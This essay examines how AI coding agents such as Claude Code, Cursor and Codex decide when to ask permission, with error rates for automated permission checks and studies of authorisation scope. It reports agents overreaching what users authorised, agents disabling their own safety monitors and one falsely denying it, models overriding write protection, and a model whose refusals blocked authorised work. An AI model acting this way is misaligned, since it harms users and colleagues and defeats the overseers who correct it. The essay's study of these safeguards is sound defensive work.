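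The two positions are closer than they first appear. Mitchell and Ghosh, who wrote the case against full autonomy with two others, later wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* with Passi. They argue that supervising agents for long periods weakens the skills and attention that supervision requires. Among other remedies, they recommend specifying in advance what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need human judgement.

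Limits don't constrain an agent that can change its own permissions or write a program that avoids them. Unless the deployer can enforce the limits from outside the agent and ensure that only people can change them, Mitchell and colleagues' objection applies in full, even if the agent has never tried to exceed its limits.

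## How coding agents decide when to ask permission

Coding agents are the best-documented products that set their level of autonomy separately for each action. Their makers have published the rules and some of the error rates, and outside researchers have tested several of the agents. The agents also work in unusually favourable conditions, because programmers keep old versions of files and automatic tests expose many mistakes within minutes.

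In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Users who tired of clicking could confine the agent to a *sandbox*, a working area with limited access to files and the network, but they had to configure it again for each new capability. They could also switch off all prompts, which left them with no protection. Auto mode is a compromise in which a permission check decides in the user's place.

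### Claude Code's three tiers

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has approved in advance, unless the approval is so broad that it would cover almost any command. These run without review. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project, which also run without review because the programmer can use version control to inspect and reverse them later. The third tier covers everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A second model decides whether each of these actions may run.

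This second model has more than twenty rules about what to block, in four groups:

- destroying data for good, or sending internal data outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code copied from elsewhere
- skipping a review, or changing systems and work that belong to others

The model then checks for exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent found the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have been a colleague's, so auto mode is meant to block such a guess.

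The check uses only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for approval, and left out the files and web pages the agent had read because they might contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by number, the check can't determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

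A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for permission.

| Tier | Factors it uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | Stakes, judged by whether the action changes anything | How sensitive the information is |
| Edits inside the project | Reversibility | Whether anyone will notice a bad edit before the code runs |
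| Everything else | Stakes, reversibility and the user's authorisation | The agent's confidence, and most legal requirements |

The check accounts for novelty only indirectly, by treating any server or storage location that the user hasn't listed as outside the trusted area. This trusted area works much like an operational design domain. The check doesn't use the agent's confidence, which is probably wise because coding agents are overconfident about their own work.

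The rules are more specific in Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. The check now blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but allows it to delete jobs it created itself. Before a command that could discard project changes not yet saved to version control, the software looks for such changes and passes the result to the check. Version control can't restore these changes, so the reversibility argument didn't cover them. The product also asks the user before the agent first reads files outside the project.

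### How often the check is wrong

The third-tier check has two stages. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about what the first flagged. Anthropic measured needless blocks on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. With both passes, needless blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%, or about 9 of the 52. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

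Whether the second pass is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is. Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches. Over 100,000 actions, the second pass would prevent about 8,100 needless blocks but let through about 10 more overreaching actions, so it is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 800 times as bad as a needless block. After a needless block, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. If we value that attempt at five cents, the second pass is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than about $40, and deleting a colleague's data could easily cost more. But this calculation leaves out how users would react. Without the second pass, an agent would reach its twentieth needless block after about 235 ordinary actions (a rate of 8.5%), compared with about 5,000 with it (0.4%), and some users would respond to the more frequent blocks by turning the check off.

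In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the check treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

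Later tests by Anthropic gave lower miss rates, though on different kinds of action.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands that paid testers also reviewed | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks devised with the safety firm Apollo Research, after improvements | not given | 7% |

The check does worst on the real actions, presumably because an agent that overreaches is usually trying to do what the user wanted. These actions are also the closest to everyday use, so the 17% figure is the most relevant for someone deciding whether to rely on auto mode, even though the sample is small.

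Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is only suggestive, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says that auto mode is arguably worse than careful manual approval of every action. However, its test with paid testers showed that few people review actions that carefully.

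### Cursor and Codex

Two competing products use the name Auto-review for a similar check. One is Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the central rule of Cursor's check is to be more lenient when the security stakes are low. The check can open the project's files before it decides, because whether a command to run a script is safe depends on what the script contains.

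Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some business customers previously had roughly 40% of their agents' actions blocked. Cursor's 4% includes justified blocks, so it isn't comparable with Claude Code's 0.4%. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so their figures show that the check is convenient but don't show how many dangerous actions it allows. They tested the check by running the same case repeatedly. If it allowed the case six times and blocked it four, they usually found that the policy was unclear and rewrote it.

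Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. An automated reviewer checked the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times.

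Codex's check missed 9.7% of invented cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it, and that it never sees actions inside the sandbox. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, a user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the check reviews the retry too. OpenAI says the check can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. So all three products weigh what the user asked for, which is not one of the five factors.

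### Showing the check what a command does

The text of a command is often poor evidence of its stakes. A standard cleanup command may delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code in another, because each project's settings determine what the command does. A check based only on the command's text can't distinguish these cases.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a check called Caper that runs each command before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working area, runs the command there with the network disabled, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

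Of 682 programming tasks in which an obvious approach would do harm, 19.7% ended in harm with no check, between 14.8% and 21.2% with six existing systems, and 6.7% with Caper. A second test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file, each paired with a safe version that is identical except that the tool does no damage. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous versions ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe versions.

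In the fairest comparison, the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in check with Caper and kept everything else the same. The rate of harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. They ran Claude Code with other companies' models, so these rates don't describe the product Anthropic sells.

Running the command to observe its effects did the most to prevent needless blocks. The check blocked 1.0% of the safe twins when it used observed effects, compared with 61.8% when a model only predicted the effects from the code, although harm was even lower with prediction, at 3.9%. When a command's effects are uncertain, reducing missed harm means blocking more harmless work, and observing the effects removes much of that uncertainty. Caper added only about half a second to each approved command.

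The timing of the judgement matters too. One of the six other systems showed the agent its changes after each command and left it to undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Relying on reversibility is risky without an independent way to notice errors.

Caper's method works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox, so the researchers disabled the network. A command may also behave differently when it runs again.

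### Stating what the user has authorised

Even a perfect report of an action's effects doesn't show whether the user wanted them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a correct set of targets, but many requests didn't fully specify it. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the permission check approves.

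The checks missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of authorised actions, respectively. Claude Code's check therefore blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Its results covered only 24 out-of-scope actions, because Claude Code's agent proposed fewer of them than the other agents did. The check missed 13 of those 24 at first, but when the researchers repeated the decisions, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

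These rates are much worse than the makers' own, mainly because the benchmark's limits are deliberately vague. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no check could have enforced it.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request to specify which environment, owner and part of the software the task covered, and reran the checks on the same actions.

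| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Needless blocks, original request | Needless blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products. Making a check stricter or looser usually reduces one kind but increases the other, so this result is much better than a stricter check could give.

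Stronger models didn't help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code missed about as many actions when they used a stronger model from the same company. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict whenever the second stage called it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its needless blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

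More information about the targets helped only when the limits were clear. When nine models were tested with the same procedure, the average miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 62% when the models were also given the results of earlier commands. Stating the limits reduced the rate to 9%, and adding the earlier results reduced it further to 2%. For example, evidence that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the stated limits cover colleagues' files.

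Clear limits improved the agents as well as the checks. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

The researchers wrote the added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, and nobody has tested how well a partial list works. Agents could make up for this by asking when a request is vague, but according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That saves time on clear requests, but it seems a mistake when the request is vague. Requests that name their targets are safer. Agents given such requests proposed out-of-scope actions in at most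 3% of tasks, compared with 31% to 75% for the broadest requests.

### Separating the facts from the policy

One of Codex's remaining errors was to treat low stakes as making up for a lack of authorisation. Its check rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its reasons included the action being reversible, limited or small.

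This is the averaging problem again, in a model's reasoning instead of a formula. One possible solution is for the model to report only facts and leave the decision to ordinary software. Beno (2026) tested such a design in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. The model answers separate questions about an action, such as whether it permanently deletes data or contacts another person. Fixed code then applies a policy that specifies, for each answer, whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

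Beno tested 24 models on invented agent actions, using 23 questions about possible hazards. Given a one-sentence definition of each hazard, the model Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the hazards present and raised a false alarm on 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. Even a 1% false-alarm rate on each of 23 independent questions would produce false alarms on about 21% of harmless actions.

Beno then added examples and counterexamples to clarify each definition. For instance, a definition of permanent deletion might exclude moving a file to the recycle bin. Jev's detection rate rose to 98.2%, and its false alarms fell to 4.8% of harmless actions. Detection improved in all 23 models still available for the comparison. On 16 new scenarios, Jev's detection rate rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and its false alarms fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions.

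Stating a boundary reduced both kinds of error, as in Yang and colleagues' study, but the evidence is weaker. Models wrote and labelled the cases using the fuller boundaries, so a model that saw only the short definition could lose marks for a reasonable reading of it. Beno also works for Agent Approve, which is developing a product of this kind. The main test gave the model the action without the user's request, so it measures how well a model can identify a deletion but not whether the model can tell that the user wanted one.

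The design's main advantage is that the model can't override a missing authorisation. If the policy forbids the agent from ever deleting other people's files and the model answers that a file belongs to someone else, the software blocks the deletion, even if the model rates it as minor. After an error, people can also check the model's answers and the policy separately. But the model's answers can still be wrong, and the software will apply the policy to a wrong answer just as strictly.

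### Authorisation as a sixth consideration

All five factors can favor an action that the agent has no permission to take. Suppose the agent finds a colleague's old test file while tidying the user's folder. Deleting it would do little harm, a backup exists, the agent has deleted thousands of such files, it is rightly sure that the file is obsolete, and no law applies. But the user asked the agent to tidy only the user's own files, and the colleague hasn't asked it to delete anything.

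Model confidence, p, can cover authorisation if an unauthorised action counts as wrong, but it then combines two questions with different answers. The agent may be 99.9% sure that the file is obsolete and only 60% sure that the request includes it. A single figure would hide the second question, which only the person asking can settle, as with the customer who wrote "cancel my account" but had two.

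*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in October 2026. One agent, which had instructions not to send messages on a workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. Both were doing routine coding tasks, according to *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026).

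OpenAI hasn't yet determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. If the agent was too zealous, it treated an ordinary instruction about messages as permission to silence an alarm. If it was evading monitoring, stating the limits more clearly would help much less, because the agent would not be misunderstanding them. The false denial is a good reason to judge agents by their actions instead of their own accounts, as Claude Code's check does.

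Other models also interpret their instructions too broadly. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who only asked questions. Three models still changed files, in 6 to 31 sessions depending on the model. In another test, the models overrode a file's write protection in 87 to 94 sessions. An explicit project rule against this stopped two models completely, but the third still did it in 13 sessions. Written limits therefore prevent many errors, but some models need a check that enforces them.

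Under Anthropic's current rules for auto mode, a user can clear a block only with a message that names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which shared branch the agent may overwrite. Each approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. This is stricter than Hedwig, which treats past approvals as evidence about future ones. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it has passed. However, the check finds these prohibitions by rereading the conversation, and the message containing one may be lost in a long session, so a user who wants a firm guarantee has to add a fixed rule.

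Requiring explicit authorisation for every action would bring back the constant prompts that auto mode was meant to remove, such as requests to approve each temporary file. OpenAI's rule of allowing low-risk actions with weak authorisation is reasonable when the user has left a detail open and the action affects only their own work. It is a poor rule when the user has set a limit or the target belongs to someone else, because the agent would be making a decision that isn't its to make. In those cases, missing authorisation should block the action as a legal prohibition would, however safe the action is or however confident the agent is.

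The person who gives permission must also be entitled to give it. On the support desk, a customer can authorise the agent to close their own account but not their former partner's. An employee who may approve refunds of up to $500 can't authorise one of $5,000, however clearly they word the request.

### Medicine, finance and public administration

Auto mode is workable largely because programmers already use tools that help them notice and reverse mistakes. Suppose a check misses 17% of overreaching actions, or 170 out of 1,000. If staff notice and fully reverse 90% of those misses, 17 do lasting harm. In a field where nobody can reverse them, all 170 do, which is ten times as many with the same miss rate. The miss rate could also easily be higher in a new field.

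The first tier transfers badly to medicine because opening a patient's record without a good reason is itself a breach of privacy, while reading a file in a software project is usually harmless. Anthropic's Claude Code already starts in manual mode by default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

The second tier works for drafts in any field. A hospital can keep every version of a discharge letter, and a tax office every version of a decision it hasn't sent. But restoring an earlier version of a prescription doesn't undo a dose the patient has taken, and correcting a bank's ledger doesn't bring back money sent to the wrong person.

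These fields also lack quick tests. A broken program often fails the next time it runs, but when an agent wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the letter looks like any other. The error is discovered only if the applicant appeals, perhaps months later, and many people never do. An office that copied auto mode would need to audit a random sample of decisions to get the information that programmers get from tests.

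Caper's approach of previewing effects could partly carry over to other work. A company can run its payroll in a test copy and compare each payment with last month's, and a benefits office can list everyone who would lose money under a new rule before it sends any letters. These previews cover only the records, so they can't show how a patient will react to a drug or what a family will do without its benefit.

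Authorisation may be easier to state outside software. Banks already have written payment limits, hospitals have rules about who may prescribe which drugs, and officials act under powers delegated by law or by a superior. A permission check could use these directly, whereas programmers seldom write down whose files an agent may delete. But an agent often takes instructions from one person when the consent that matters is someone else's. If a doctor told an agent to book an operation, the check would pass because an authorised user had given a clear instruction, even if the patient had not agreed to the operation.
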